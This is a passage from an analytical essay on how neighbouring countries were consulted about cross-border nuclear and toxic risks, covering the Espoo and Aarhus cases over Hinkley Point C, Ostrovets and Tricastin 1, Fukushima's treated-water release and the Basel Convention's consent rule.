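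In October 2013 the committee asked several governments whether the plant was likely to affect them. Norway, the Netherlands and Austria replied that a major accident could affect them. Ireland mentioned the study in its reply but, according to Friends of the Irish Environment, left out the effects the study predicted. Irish people therefore had to rely on a campaign group to make a case that their government had avoided making.

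In 2016 the committee found that Britain had broken the convention. It reasoned that Britain had to notify other countries because, given the type of plant and its location, nobody could rule out significant harm abroad from a major accident. It recommended that Britain discuss with other governments whether notification would still be useful. Britain nevertheless signed the contracts for the £18 billion project that September.

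The committee went further in March 2017, when it asked Britain to consider refraining from further work on the site, according to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. This was weaker than the request to suspend work that headlines reported, and building continued.

### How unlikely can a "likely" accident be?

An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, had meanwhile put the same question to the English courts. The government argued that it had to consult people abroad only about harm that was a "real risk", not a bare possibility, as BBC News' *An Taisce Hinkley Point nuclear plant challenge fails* reports. The High Court accepted this in December 2013, and the Court of Appeal agreed the following year.

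Local Government Lawyer's *An Taisce loses Hinkley Point case at Court of Appeal* explains that the legal argument was about whether an accident expected once in 10 million years could count as "likely". Under European nature conservation law, harm to a protected site counts as likely unless objective evidence rules it out. The judges held that this stricter test did not apply to environmental assessments, and they declined to follow the committee's precautionary approach.

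The committee's own test for notification dates from the dispute over Ukraine's canal in the Danube delta. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) restates that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". Under this test, a state would almost always have to notify others about a reactor. European nuclear regulators said in 2014 that Fukushima had again shown that a severe accident cannot be completely excluded anywhere, a statement that Joint Project (2023), a network of groups critical of nuclear power, often cites when arguing for wider consultation.

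Britain's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "likely". If every conceivable accident counted as likely, the word would exclude nothing, and every reactor in Europe would require consultation with most of the continent. But if only probable harm counts, it is hard to see why the governments that wrote the treaty listed nuclear power stations, since their normal operation seldom harms anyone abroad.

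Some arithmetic helps show what the disagreement is about. If each of Hinkley's two reactors had a 1 in 10 million chance of a severe accident every year and ran for 60 years, the chance of an accident over the life of the station would be about 1 in 83,000. If the accident did £100 billion of damage, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss would be about £1.2 million. A loss that small is no reason to abandon an £18 billion power station, and barely a reason to consult neighbouring countries, because their comments would remove only a small part of it.

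The case for consulting them depends largely on whether the figures are right. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and four of them have released large amounts of radioactivity, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one release per 5,000 reactor-years, about two thousand times the assumed rate of 1 in 10 million. Modern designs are much safer, so the historical record surely overstates the danger at Hinkley. Yet engineers have to calculate a rate that low because nobody can observe it, and they may have overlooked something. Even a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is a thousand times higher would make the expected loss about eleven times as large.

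The best argument for the committee's position is that people in Ireland and Germany would have wanted to check Britain's estimate of the risk, and Britain used that estimate to deny them the chance. They also stood to get none of the electricity. Even when a very low probability of an accident is a good reason to approve a reactor, it is a poor reason not to tell the neighbours about it.

### The German public and the Aarhus Convention

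The Aarhus Convention, signed in 1998, gave Germans another way to complain. It gives members of the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. Unlike the Espoo Convention, it also lets anyone bring a complaint to its Compliance Committee.

According to Oireachtas (2017), a record of the Irish parliament, the Aarhus committee adopted its findings on the Hinkley complaints, which concerned both Britain and Germany, on 19 June 2017. It found that Britain had not given the public in Germany a proper chance to learn about the project and take part. A government deciding whom to inform must consider how much harm an accident could do, even if the risk is very small. According to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, Britain replied that it expected the plant to do no significant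 environmental harm abroad, the same forecast that the complaint had challenged.

Most duties in the law on cross-border harm run from one government to another. The Aarhus finding addressed this gap by holding that a government owed something directly to people in another country, whether or not their own government had asked for it. The treaty's members endorsed the finding that September, but it came more than four years after the power station was approved and did not reopen the decision to build.

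### What the members decided about Hinkley

The Espoo members were due to vote on the committee's findings at a meeting in Minsk, Belarus, in June 2017, but they put off all the decisions on compliance. In statements at the meeting, compiled in the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2017), the EU regretted the delay but called it necessary for reaching consensus. The energy campaigner Seman (2017), in *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests*, blamed the EU for the delay. Seman wrote that EU governments had spent much of the meeting in closed talks and that those with nuclear industries had pressed the others not to endorse the findings.

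Six weeks later, Britain offered Germany part of what a proper notification would have provided. The British energy department's letter, *ESPOO IMPLEMENATION COMMITTEE RECOMMENDATIONS* (2017), supplied up-to-date environmental information and gave Germans 12 weeks to comment. Britain promised to publish a summary of the comments and its response to any substantial points, but maintained that it had never broken the convention. If the comments revealed likely harm, Britain would "look at how the regulatory regime might address" it, but it offered no prospect of withdrawing an approval that was already four years old.

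In February 2019 the members held a special session and adopted a decision on Britain's compliance. They usually decide by consensus, but this decision needed a vote and passed with the required three-quarters majority. The Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) records that the members described such decisions as binding on everyone. The members attached no penalty to the decision, and work at Hinkley continued. In January 2024 EDF expected the first reactor to start between 2029 and 2031.

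The complaints had more effect on Britain's next nuclear station, Sizewell C in Suffolk. World Nuclear News' *UK sees no transboundary issues with Sizewell C* reports that Britain again expected no significant effects abroad, but this time chose to inform the treaty's signatories. Ireland received its notice in July 2020 and held a nationwide consultation, as Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* records. Austria sent technical questions, and Environment Agency Austria reports that written answers arrived in April 2022. Britain approved the station that July. People abroad could therefore comment two years before the decision, although they had no more power over it than before.

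### Ostrovets

Belarus built its first nuclear plant at Ostrovets, about 45 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. A Russian state company supplied the two reactors, and Russia lent most of the money. Unlike Britain, Belarus started the Espoo procedure. It notified Lithuania, sent it an assessment and held a hearing in Vilnius in 2010. Lithuania complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011 that Belarus had not answered its questions, especially about why the plant had to be so close to a city of more than half a million people.

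The committee found in 2013 that Belarus had broken several of the treaty's rules, and the member states endorsed that finding in June 2014. They told Belarus to continue the procedure with Lithuania, but builders had already begun work on both reactors, and consultation about a site is of little use once construction has started.

Lithuania also had trouble finding out what was happening during construction. In July 2016 workers dropped the pressure vessel for the first reactor. The public learned of it about two weeks later from an opposition politician, and officials confirmed it only after that. The Russian supplier replaced the vessel. But in 2018 Belarus let European nuclear regulators review its tests of how the plant would withstand earthquakes, floods and loss of power, which gave outside experts some chance to check its safety.

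When Belarus hosted the members in Minsk in 2017, they postponed several decisions, including the one on the committee's conclusions about the choice of site. They adopted those conclusions at the special session of February 2019, also by a three-quarters vote. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* reports that Belarus breached three articles of the convention. Belarus's assessment had mentioned other possible locations, but according to Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* (2019), the members found too little information about why it had chosen Ostrovets.

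Belarus said it was deeply disappointed. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the committee had never explained what was missing, that the convention does not define "sufficient" information, and that Belarus had not had a proper chance to answer the claims. The objection about the definition has some force, because a government should be able to tell in advance how much it has to disclose. Still, the convention requires a description of reasonable alternatives, and nobody can judge the choice of site from a file that names other sites without showing why they were worse.

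The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. A month later the members adopted another decision on the case, and Belarus and Lithuania continued to send the committee annual reports and comment on each other's. The second reactor joined the grid in May 2023. That December, with both reactors running and more than twelve years after the complaint, the members again declared Belarus in breach. In *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*, Lithuania's Ministry of Environment described the decision as unanimous.

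Lithuania cited the 2019 decision as proof that Belarus had violated international law. It had passed a law in 2017 to keep the plant's electricity off its market, and when the first reactor started, it stopped buying electricity from Belarus. It was concerned about safety, but it also wanted to depend less on Russia and its allies. The boycott did not reduce the risk to Vilnius.

### Tricastin 1 and the extension of old reactors

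Many European reactors are reaching the end of their design lifetimes. Governments disagreed for years about whether extending a reactor's life counts as a project under the convention. In 2014 the committee found Ukraine in breach for extending the lives of two reactors at Rivne, but the member states limited the ruling to that case. Seman counted 93 ageing reactors in line for extensions over the following decade, which may help to explain the states' caution. In December 2020 the members endorsed guidance on when an extension requires an assessment.

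France had the most at stake, with 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts each at eight plants. Their licences have no end date, but the nuclear regulator reviews each reactor every ten years. The designers assumed a service life of 40 years, so the fourth review determines the conditions for running a reactor longer. Tricastin 1, in the Rhône valley, was the test case. Italy wrote to France in January 2021 to say that it might be affected and to ask to take part. The regulator set the final conditions for the reactor in June 2023 without any cross-border consultation.

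Greenpeace France took the matter to the Implementation Committee. France replied that its law contains no such thing as a design life or a lifetime extension, and that the modifications to the reactor had no effect abroad. The committee examined these arguments in September 2023, and UNECE sets out its reasoning:

1. The absence of the term from French law was irrelevant, because the guidance looks at what actually happens. The French regulator had itself written that continuing beyond 40 years required new design studies or replacement equipment.
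2. The changes looked like a major change to the plant. The regulator expected "very significant" safety improvements, and EDF put the average cost at €235 million per reactor, or about €7.5 billion for all 32.
3. The committee had already told France that extensions could affect other countries, and it saw no sign that France had notified anyone or replied to Italy.

France's argument about the modifications is better than it may look, because they make the reactor safer than it would be if it kept running without them. But if France had closed Tricastin 1 after 40 years, the neighbours would have faced no risk of an accident in its core. An environmental assessment is supposed to consider that alternative too, and the safety review did not cover whether France still needed the reactor.

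The committee opened a formal case and invited France to a hearing in June 2024. In November 2025 it found France in breach, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The member states still had to confirm the finding and were due to meet in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026.

On 23 November three campaign groups from Germany, Luxembourg and the Swiss border region warned that France intended to block it. In a statement that nuclear-news published in English, they called on the other governments to resist and said the committee had identified 13 more French extensions that did not follow the rules. The groups did not say how they knew what France intended, and they have campaigned against these reactors for years.

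France could not have blocked the finding alone if the other members had insisted on a vote, as they did over Hinkley and Ostrovets. It would have needed allies, most obviously the other EU countries. The EU's 27 members make up well over half of the treaty's 44 member states, and no decision can win the required three quarters of the votes without their support. In June 2026, in statements compiled by its Council, the EU only took note of the draft decisions on compliance, but openly backed Poland in the dispute over its border barrier. As of 5 December, the day after the Geneva meeting closed, no reports were readily available on whether the members had confirmed the finding against France.

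French practice had meanwhile begun to change. By June 2026 France had put six old reactors through an environmental impact assessment, according to Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026). They included Tricastin 3 and 4. France called the procedure a public consultation on a safety review, while Environment Agency Austria's *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026) treats it as a lifetime extension under the Espoo Convention. Either way, campaigners could send France their objections through the Austrian government and the city of Vienna.

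Their main objection was that France still had not assessed any alternatives. It had published neither a long-term forecast of its electricity needs nor a comparison with other ways of meeting them. They also wanted France to calculate the effects of the worst accident whose probability is not zero and show where in Europe the fallout would land. France now lets its neighbours comment on old reactors, but, as in the Hinkley dispute, the two sides still disagree about how improbable an accident must be before France can leave it out of the documents.

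### What the neighbours gained

None of the complaints stopped, moved or noticeably delayed a reactor. The dates largely explain why:

| Plant | Committee finds a breach | Member states decide | The plant by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C | 2016 | 2019 | Under construction, nearly six years after approval |
| Ostrovets | 2013, with later findings on the site | 2014, 2019, 2020 and 2023 | Under construction in 2014, running from 2020 |
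| Tricastin 1 | 2025 | Due in December 2026 | Running, more than three years after the regulator set its conditions |

The committee cannot halt a project, so a government that keeps building can expect to finish its reactor before the final ruling. An earlier ruling might not have changed much, because each government could have considered the comments and still approved the same reactor.

The complaints did more for people living near later projects. After the Hinkley case, Britain notified its neighbours about Sizewell C. France began to assess its old reactors after the committee took up the case of Tricastin 1. In the Netherlands, Greenpeace complained that the government had extended the life of the Borssele reactor without properly notifying other countries. The committee closed that case without finding a breach, but by then the Dutch had consulted ten countries about a further extension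 beyond 2033. The timing of these changes suggests that the governments wanted to avoid another complaint, and so does Britain's decision to change its practice while denying that it had to. They may have had other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits at home.

Embarrassment only influences governments that care about it, and Belarus seems to have cared less than Britain. Even governments that usually comply have begun to resist. Before the Aarhus Convention's meeting in November 2025, Britain indicated that it would refuse to endorse findings against it about public consultation on draft environmental laws, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. The EU prepared a proposal to postpone decisions on some recent findings, arguing that governments needed more time to study them. In 2017, however, members endorsed the finding about Hinkley and the German public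 within three months.

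## The release of treated water from Fukushima

When Japan decided to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station into the Pacific, its neighbours had no treaty procedure like Espoo's. Japan also had unusually strong scientific support, because the predicted radiation doses were tiny and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted them. The dispute was therefore more about what a government owes its neighbours when the risk to them is probably harmless than about whether the water would hurt anyone.

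### What the water contains

An earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power on 11 March 2011, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has had to cool the melted fuel with water ever since. Groundwater and rain also leak in and pick up radioactive material. By 2023 TEPCO had stored about 1.3 million tonnes of water in more than 1,000 tanks.

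The IAEA's July 2023 review, included in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Report on the dialogues between the Government of Japan and the PIF* (the Pacific Islands Forum), describes how the water is treated. TEPCO first removes most of the caesium and strontium, which account for most of the radioactivity. It then runs the water through the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), which uses chemical reactions and filters to remove all but small traces of 62 other radioactive substances. ALPS leaves some carbon-14 and all of the tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is part of the water itself. Tritium's radiation is too weak to get through a sheet of paper, so it is mainly a concern inside the body. Half of any amount of tritium decays in 12.3 years.

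TEPCO releases the water in batches:

1. It stirs a batch, takes samples and tests them for 29 radioactive substances, and outside laboratories test them too. The batch can go only if everything except tritium is within legal limits.
2. It dilutes the batch more than 100 times with seawater, to below 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is about seven times higher.
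3. The mixture flows out through a tunnel under the seabed, about a kilometre from the coast.

Japan also limits the total release to 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year, about 0.06 grams. The Pacific already contains about 8.4 kilograms, according to a nuclear materials scientist cited in Islands Business' *Japan's Fukushima wastewater plan is safe, says expert on Pacific islands panel*.

### The decision of April 2021

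Two groups of Japanese experts studied disposal methods from 2013 to 2020. The second held public hearings and compared five methods in detail. It concluded that evaporating the water and releasing it into the sea were the most practical methods, and that a release into the sea would be easier to monitor. In April 2021 the government decided to release the water into the sea over about 30 years. It argued that decommissioning the plant required clearing the tanks, and that nuclear plants around the world routinely discharge tritium.

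People had reasons to distrust TEPCO. In 2018 it admitted that most of the treated water still exceeded the legal limits for substances other than tritium and would need treating again. In 2015 the government and the company promised Fukushima's fishermen not to dispose of the water without their understanding, and the fishermen opposed the release.

Pacific islanders had an even smaller part in the decision. Japan's record of briefings for their governments begins in June 2021, two months after the announcement. TEPCO published its first assessment of the release's effects on people and the environment that November.

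### The Pacific Islands Forum's scientists

The Pacific Islands Forum has 18 members, including Australia, New Zealand, the Marshall Islands and French Polynesia. In *Statement On Japan Decision To Release Fukushima Treated Water Into Pacific*, published by Scoop, the Forum urged Japan to wait for further consultation and an independent expert review. In December 2021 its members appointed their own panel of five scientists from American and Australian institutions, partly because the islands lacked the expertise to judge Japan's data.

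Japan's foreign ministry lists six meetings with the panel and nine sets of data or written answers between March 2022 and June 2023, far more than the Marshallese had received in 1954. But the panel complained that TEPCO had measured only a quarter of the tanks in more than four years, according to Samoa Observer's *Japan's wastewater dumping not urgent*. The panel also found readings of tellurium-127, which decays within days and should have disappeared long before. SPREP's *Pacific assessment and concerns with respect to plans to discharge nuclear wastewater* (2023), a submission by the region's environmental agency, calls the data "inadequate, incomplete and inconsistent".

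Japan replied that it did not need to know exactly what was in every tank, because it would test each batch before release and treat the water again if necessary. The panel thought it unsound to leave important checks until just before discharge. Japan has the stronger argument on protecting the ocean, because the tests should keep water from the worst tanks on land if ALPS fails to clean it. The panel's point matters more for the decision to release the water, since Japan committed itself to a 30-year programme before it had shown that the treatment would work on all of it.

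The panel also objected that TEPCO had paid too little attention to tritium that becomes part of living tissue, which stays in the body longer than tritium in water. TEPCO then revised its assessment, and the estimated doses hardly changed, even though it assumed that all the tritium in seafood was in this form. The panel's members believed that Japan had responded to them, whereas the IAEA credits discussions with its own experts, and both accounts may be right.

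In February 2023 a Forum delegation went to Tokyo to ask for a postponement. Japan's prime minister promised never to approve a discharge that endangered people in Japan or the Pacific islands. Japanese officials held talks with all 18 Forum members over the next five months, but Japan did not postpone the release.

### The IAEA's dose estimates

Soon after announcing the plan, Japan asked the IAEA to review it. The agency's task force included specialists from eleven countries, among them China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. They served as individuals rather than as government representatives. On 4 July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

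The review drew on TEPCO's estimates for someone living near the plant with habits, such as eating local seafood, that would expose them more than most people:

| Dose | Millisieverts (mSv) |
|---|---|
| Normal releases, per year | 0.000002 to 0.00004 |
| An accidental leak of undiluted water | 0.0002 to 0.01 |
| Japanese regulator's ceiling for the releases, per year | 0.05 |
| General limit for the public, per year | 1 |

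The dose from normal releases would be below the regulator's ceiling even if the highest estimate were a thousand times too low. The revised estimate for an adult in Papeete after the 1974 French nuclear test is more than 20,000 times the highest estimate for normal releases from Fukushima.

The estimates partly support the panel's complaint that public discussion focused too much on tritium. For one group of tanks, tritium accounts for less than 2 per cent of the dose to an adult who eats a lot of seafood, and iodine-129 for more than half. But the total dose is minute, and some of the other substances count towards it only because TEPCO assumed they were present at the lowest level its instruments could detect.

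The radiation researcher Tony Hooker, a member of the Forum's panel, publicly disagreed with the fears about seafood. When asked before the release, he said he would eat fish that had swum in the treated water.

### Concrete and the question of who benefits

The IAEA did not compare the release with other ways of dealing with the water. Japan had requested the review after making its decision, so the agency also left out the details of how Japan had justified its choice. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in the foreword that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of the policy. In 2020 the agency had found the Japanese experts' comparison sufficiently comprehensive, but the panel did not make its own main proposal until two years later.

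That proposal was to treat the water with ALPS and then use it to make concrete for sea walls or for structures at the plant. The concrete would trap tritium's weak radiation, and no water would enter the ocean. Hooker co-wrote the June 2023 paper that set out the idea. A person can consistently believe that the fish would be safe and that Japan should still have examined an alternative.

Japan objected that heat from the setting cement would evaporate some of the tritium, that salt would weaken the concrete, that the site had no room for a concrete works, and that the law would treat the concrete as radioactive waste. It also said the concrete would amount to several million cubic metres, which is realistic. A cubic metre of concrete typically takes 150 to 200 litres of water, so 1.3 million tonnes of water would make between 6.5 and 9 million cubic metres, roughly a tenth of the ready-mixed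 concrete Japan uses in a year. That is too much for one site, but a country that builds long sea walls could use it. The legal objection is probably the most serious, because other Japanese towns would have to accept structures made with the water.

In IEER's *Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023), every panel member except Hooker argued that Japan had never seriously analysed this option. They said that the scheme Japan studied in 2016 used concrete differently, that they would have rejected it too, and that the technical problems with their own option were minor or solvable. Their complaint seems fair, because Japan's published answer lists reasons but includes no detailed cost or design study.

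The panel also asked who would benefit. *TEPCO radioactive water dumping plan and IAEA General Safety Guide 8* (Makhijani, 2023) compared the plan with an IAEA guide that requires an activity's benefits to individuals and society to outweigh its harm, including economic and social damage as well as radiation. The panel pointed out that the Pacific islands would get no benefit from the release, so any harm, however small, would leave them worse off. Japan replied that the guide requires a benefit to society overall, not to each country. The four scientists answered that if the whole Pacific counted as one society, its other governments should have taken part in the decision.

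This is a good argument for consultation, but it goes too far as a rule for deciding. Many factories and power stations send traces of pollution to countries that don't benefit from them, and the panel's reading would let those countries object to all of them. Counting economic damage is also difficult, because unfounded fear of contaminated fish can hurt fishermen as much as real contamination. Counting that damage in full would let people who spread false alarms make a safe project unjustifiable, while leaving it out would let a government ignore losses it could easily have predicted.

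The islanders' distrust is grounded in the history of nuclear testing in the Pacific rather than in a mistaken belief about tritium. In January 2023 Henry Puna, the Forum's secretary general, warned of "another major nuclear contamination disaster at the hands of others". The Business Standard's *Pacific islands urge Japan to delay release of Fukushima waste* linked his remarks to the American and French tests. Officials had told people in the Marshall Islands and French Polynesia that they were safe when they were not. This history does not make Japan's figures wrong, but it explains why islanders wanted to choose the scientists who checked them.

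### China's seafood ban

The release began on 24 August 2023. The same day, China, which had been the largest foreign buyer of Japanese seafood, banned all of it. Chinese officials argued that water that had touched melted fuel was unlike the discharge from a working reactor. That is true, and it is why Japan needs ALPS, but it does not explain a ban on fish from every part of Japan when the estimated doses even near Fukushima were so low. Several Chinese nuclear plants also release more tritium each year than Japan's limit allows.

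The ban nevertheless gave China leverage that the Pacific islands lacked. In September 2024 Japan and the IAEA agreed to let other countries take a larger part in monitoring, and China said it would gradually resume imports. It reopened its market to most Japanese regions in June 2025, then closed it again that November during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan. The timing supports the view that politics drove much of the opposition.

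Japanese fishermen bore much of the loss. By August 2026 TEPCO had paid 96.7 billion yen (about $600 million) on some 1,100 claims over the release, according to CGTN's *Fukushima nuclear wastewater discharge marks three years amid concerns* (2026). The national fishing federation still opposed the release and complained that lost markets had not recovered, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026).

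### Monitoring results up to 2026

The results so far have supported Japan's predictions. The IAEA reaffirmed its conclusions in its first full report after the release began (IAEA, 2024) and again in September 2025 (American Nuclear Society, *IAEA report confirms safety of discharged Fukushima water*). Ten laboratories from Japan, China, South Korea, New Zealand, Russia, Switzerland and the IAEA also analysed seawater and flounder collected near the plant in September 2025. Their results nearly matched, apart from one Russian laboratory's tritium reading (日本時事新聞, *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値*, 2026). The Chinese government objected to the release, so agreement from a Chinese laboratory is especially good evidence.

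The release has been slow to empty the tanks. By 13 November 2026 TEPCO had completed 25 rounds and discharged about 196,000 tonnes, according to Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026). About 1.22 million tonnes remained. Ziegler calculates in *Trotz Einleitung ins Meer lagern in Fukushima Daiichi noch 1,243 Millionen Tonnen* (2026) that the stored volume fell by only 7.6 per cent in the first three years, because new contaminated water keeps arriving. At that pace it would take more than 30 more years to empty the tanks, though TEPCO has recently sped up the release. This weakens the argument that Japan had no time to study alternatives, since a year or two spent on the concrete proposal would have made little difference to such a long programme.

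### What the panel gained

The panel did not change the disposal method or the limits. It did not noticeably delay the release either, since Japan planned in 2021 to start in about two years and started after 28 months. This weakens the complaint that the panel's objections held up a safe project.

It mainly gained information and answers. Japan shared measurements it might otherwise have kept private, gave written reasons for rejecting the concrete option, and accepted that the IAEA's guide on weighing benefits against harm was relevant. The panel may also have improved how TEPCO's assessment accounted for tritium.

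The panel's late start limited its influence. The Forum appointed it eight months after Japan had decided to release the water, when Japan had already rejected the alternatives the panel would argue for. Pacific leaders had also recognised the IAEA as the international authority on nuclear safety, so when the agency sided with Japan, they had to choose between it and their own scientists. Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, said he was satisfied with the agency's report. Radio Free's *rabuka pif undermine credibility of pacific experts over japans nuclear waste dumping* (2023) quotes a campaigner who called this kind of response a "blatant disregard" of the panel's advice. Leaders could reasonably have trusted the IAEA on radiation doses, but its report did not answer the panel's questions about alternatives.

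In July 2024 Pacific leaders and Japan agreed on how to handle the release, according to *Pacific leaders, Japan agree on Fukushima radioactive water discharge* (2024). PINA reports that Pacific foreign ministers later agreed to bring back the panel and discussed developing the region's own ocean monitoring. New Zealand was the only Forum member with a laboratory in the September 2025 comparison, so most of the islands still depend on other countries' measurements.

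## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The five questions, put to each case in turn, give these answers:

| Case | Told beforehand? | Able to check the facts? | Heard by those who decided? | Decision changed? | Redress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail smelter | No | Yes, from automatic recorders | Yes | Emission controls | Paid to the US government |
| Marshall Islands | Little in 1954, more in 1956 | No | Yes, at the United Nations | Precautions only | Partial |
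| Nevada downwinders | Of the site, not of test times | No | In court, afterwards | No | Yes, from 1990, in listed areas |
| Semipalatinsk | No | No | Yes, from 1989 | Site closed | Small, paid by Kazakhstan |
| Ghana and Nigeria (Sahara tests) | Yes | Nigeria withheld results | Through diplomacy | Perhaps | None |
| Australia and New Zealand (Pacific tests) | Yes | Yes | In court, without France | Partly, with a binding promise | None |
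| French Polynesians | Not of fallout | Not for decades | Hardly | No | Very little before 2018 |
| Bhopal | No | No | No | No | Small payments from 1992 |
| Hinkley Point C and Tricastin 1 | No | In part | After approval | No | No accident |
| Ostrovets | Yes | In part | Yes | No | No accident |
| Pacific islands (Fukushima water) | After the decision | Yes | After the decision | No | No measurable harm |

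Nearly all the exposed populations got some kind of hearing, but only those at Trail and Semipalatinsk clearly changed the activity that threatened them. Both changes came long after the harm began.

Exposed populations received redress more often than they gained influence, probably because a state can compensate people after a programme has ended without having to give the programme up. The United States stopped testing in the Marshall Islands in 1958 and agreed the main settlement 28 years later. Its compensation law of 1990 also came 28 years after the last open-air tests in Nevada. France waited 14 years after its last test to offer compensation.

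### Five explanations for who was heard

Eleven cases are too few to separate causes that usually occur together, but each of five common explanations fits at least one case well and at least one other poorly.

Having their own government made the most visible difference to whether people in the Pacific were heard in the 1970s. Fallout from French nuclear tests reached both Polynesians and their neighbours. Australia and New Zealand obtained a court order covering their own territory and then a binding promise from France, while the Polynesians had no state to sue for them. A government can bring a complaint that its people cannot bring alone, but it may choose not to, as in Algeria, where the president let the French tests continue after independence.

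The American downwinders could vote and sue in the country that made the decisions, and this helped them. Congress added money to their compensation fund when it ran out, but was under no such pressure to do so for the Marshallese. Yet voters in Nevada and Utah never stopped a test, while people in Kazakhstan did, despite having no free elections for most of the period. A small group of voters can bargain for money in a legislature because the payments cost everyone else little, but it can hardly outvote supporters of a weapons programme. An election helped even in Kazakhstan, because it gave Olzhas Suleimenov the television time to reveal the leak.

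Independent measurements worked best at Trail, where the arbitrators relied heavily on the sulphur dioxide recorders. The Pacific islands also had their own experts and a good deal of data on the Fukushima water, but they had little influence. Later measurements, however, supported Japan. Good data help whichever side is right, so this case gives reason to doubt that measurement will win a dispute, but not that it can establish the facts.

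The reactor disputes suggest that timing matters, because at Ostrovets the first ruling came when both reactors were already under construction. But an early hearing may also achieve nothing. Britain notified Ireland about Sizewell C two years before the decision and then approved the plant. Late objections are not always hopeless, since the Soviet Union gave up nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk after forty years of investment there.

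The fifth explanation is leverage, which means the exposed people or their government had something the deciding state wanted. China closed the largest foreign market for Japanese seafood and a year later gained a larger role in monitoring the water. Lithuania refused to buy electricity from Belarus, which started both reactors at Ostrovets anyway. The outcomes may have differed because Japan gave up little by sharing samples, whereas Belarus would have had to abandon the whole plant.

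Leverage seems to best explain which decisions changed. Coal miners threatened to strike over Semipalatinsk while Moscow was losing control of Kazakhstan, and the United States backed the Trail farmers. Votes better explain who received full compensation.

### Nuclear colonialism and its critics

All five explanations take as given the choice of whom to expose. Acheson and Varella (2025) examine that choice in *WILPF Submission to the UN Office of the High Commissioner*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. They argue that nuclear states deliberately put test sites far from their own centres of power, on colonised or occupied land. They see the same pattern in uranium mining in the Belgian Congo and northern Canada and in the storage of radioactive waste, and they regard closed archives as a continuation of it. They quote a 2017 statement by 35 Indigenous groups,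 who said that nobody had ever asked their permission to poison their soil, food and water, and that they had never given it.

France's move of its nuclear tests from Algeria to Polynesia fits the colonial account closely. The Nevada tests fit it less well, since many of the people downwind in Utah were white American citizens. A critic could say that planners just wanted remote places with few voters, and that colonies often fit that description. Defenders of the account can answer that the Nevada site is also on land the Western Shoshone claim under an 1863 treaty.

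Remoteness probably explains much of the choice of sites, but not why the United States sent people back to Rongelap, a contaminated atoll, and valued the data their bodies would provide.

Okafor-Yarwood (2020) makes a parallel argument about toxic waste, using cases from Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Ghana to argue that dumping in the Gulf of Guinea amounts to environmental racism. The American legal scholar Vicki Been questioned an earlier version of this claim in 1994. Studies in the United States had found waste sites in Black neighbourhoods without checking who lived there when the sites opened, and cheap housing might have drawn poorer residents later. Her objection is fair for landfills in American cities, but it does not apply to Bikini or to waste that arrives by ship, because in those cases the hazard was brought to people who already lived there.

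Price is the more serious alternative explanation for the waste trade, because a dishonest trader will use the cheapest port no matter who lives near it. Some remedies, such as apologies, depend on which explanation is right. But Okafor-Yarwood's main legal proposal, that African countries apply the existing waste treaties in full, makes sense either way.

### Consent under the Basel Convention

One of those treaties gives governments a power to refuse, which the affected states in the earlier cases lacked. Events in Koko, a fishing village in the Niger Delta, did much to shape it. In mid-1988, Nigerian officials found more than 2,000 drums of toxic Italian waste there, which a farmer had been storing in his yard without knowing what they held. The drums leaked, and several villagers became seriously ill, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Nigeria seized an Italian ship and withdrew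 its ambassador from Italy. Italy then took the waste back, and Nigeria made such dumping a crime, according to *Environmental Protection in Nigeria* (Ogbodo, 2009).

People in Italian ports did not want the drums either. In Manfredonia, where a chemical works had already polluted the town, residents closed shops, schools and streets for over a month to keep one of the two ships out. Taranto accepted the ship in April 1989.

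Olsen and Princen's *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South* calls Koko a catalyst for the negotiations that produced the Basel Convention in March 1989. Many African countries were already calling for a ban, and the United Nations had adopted guidelines on hazardous waste in 1987, so Koko was not the only cause.

The convention's central rule is prior informed consent. The text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* sets out how it works:

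1. The exporting country notifies the importing country and any transit countries in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice must state clearly how the shipment would affect health and the environment.
2. The importing country agrees, with or without conditions, refuses, or asks for more information.
3. The exporting country may not let the waste leave until the importing country has agreed in writing and has confirmed that a contract requires the waste to be managed safely.

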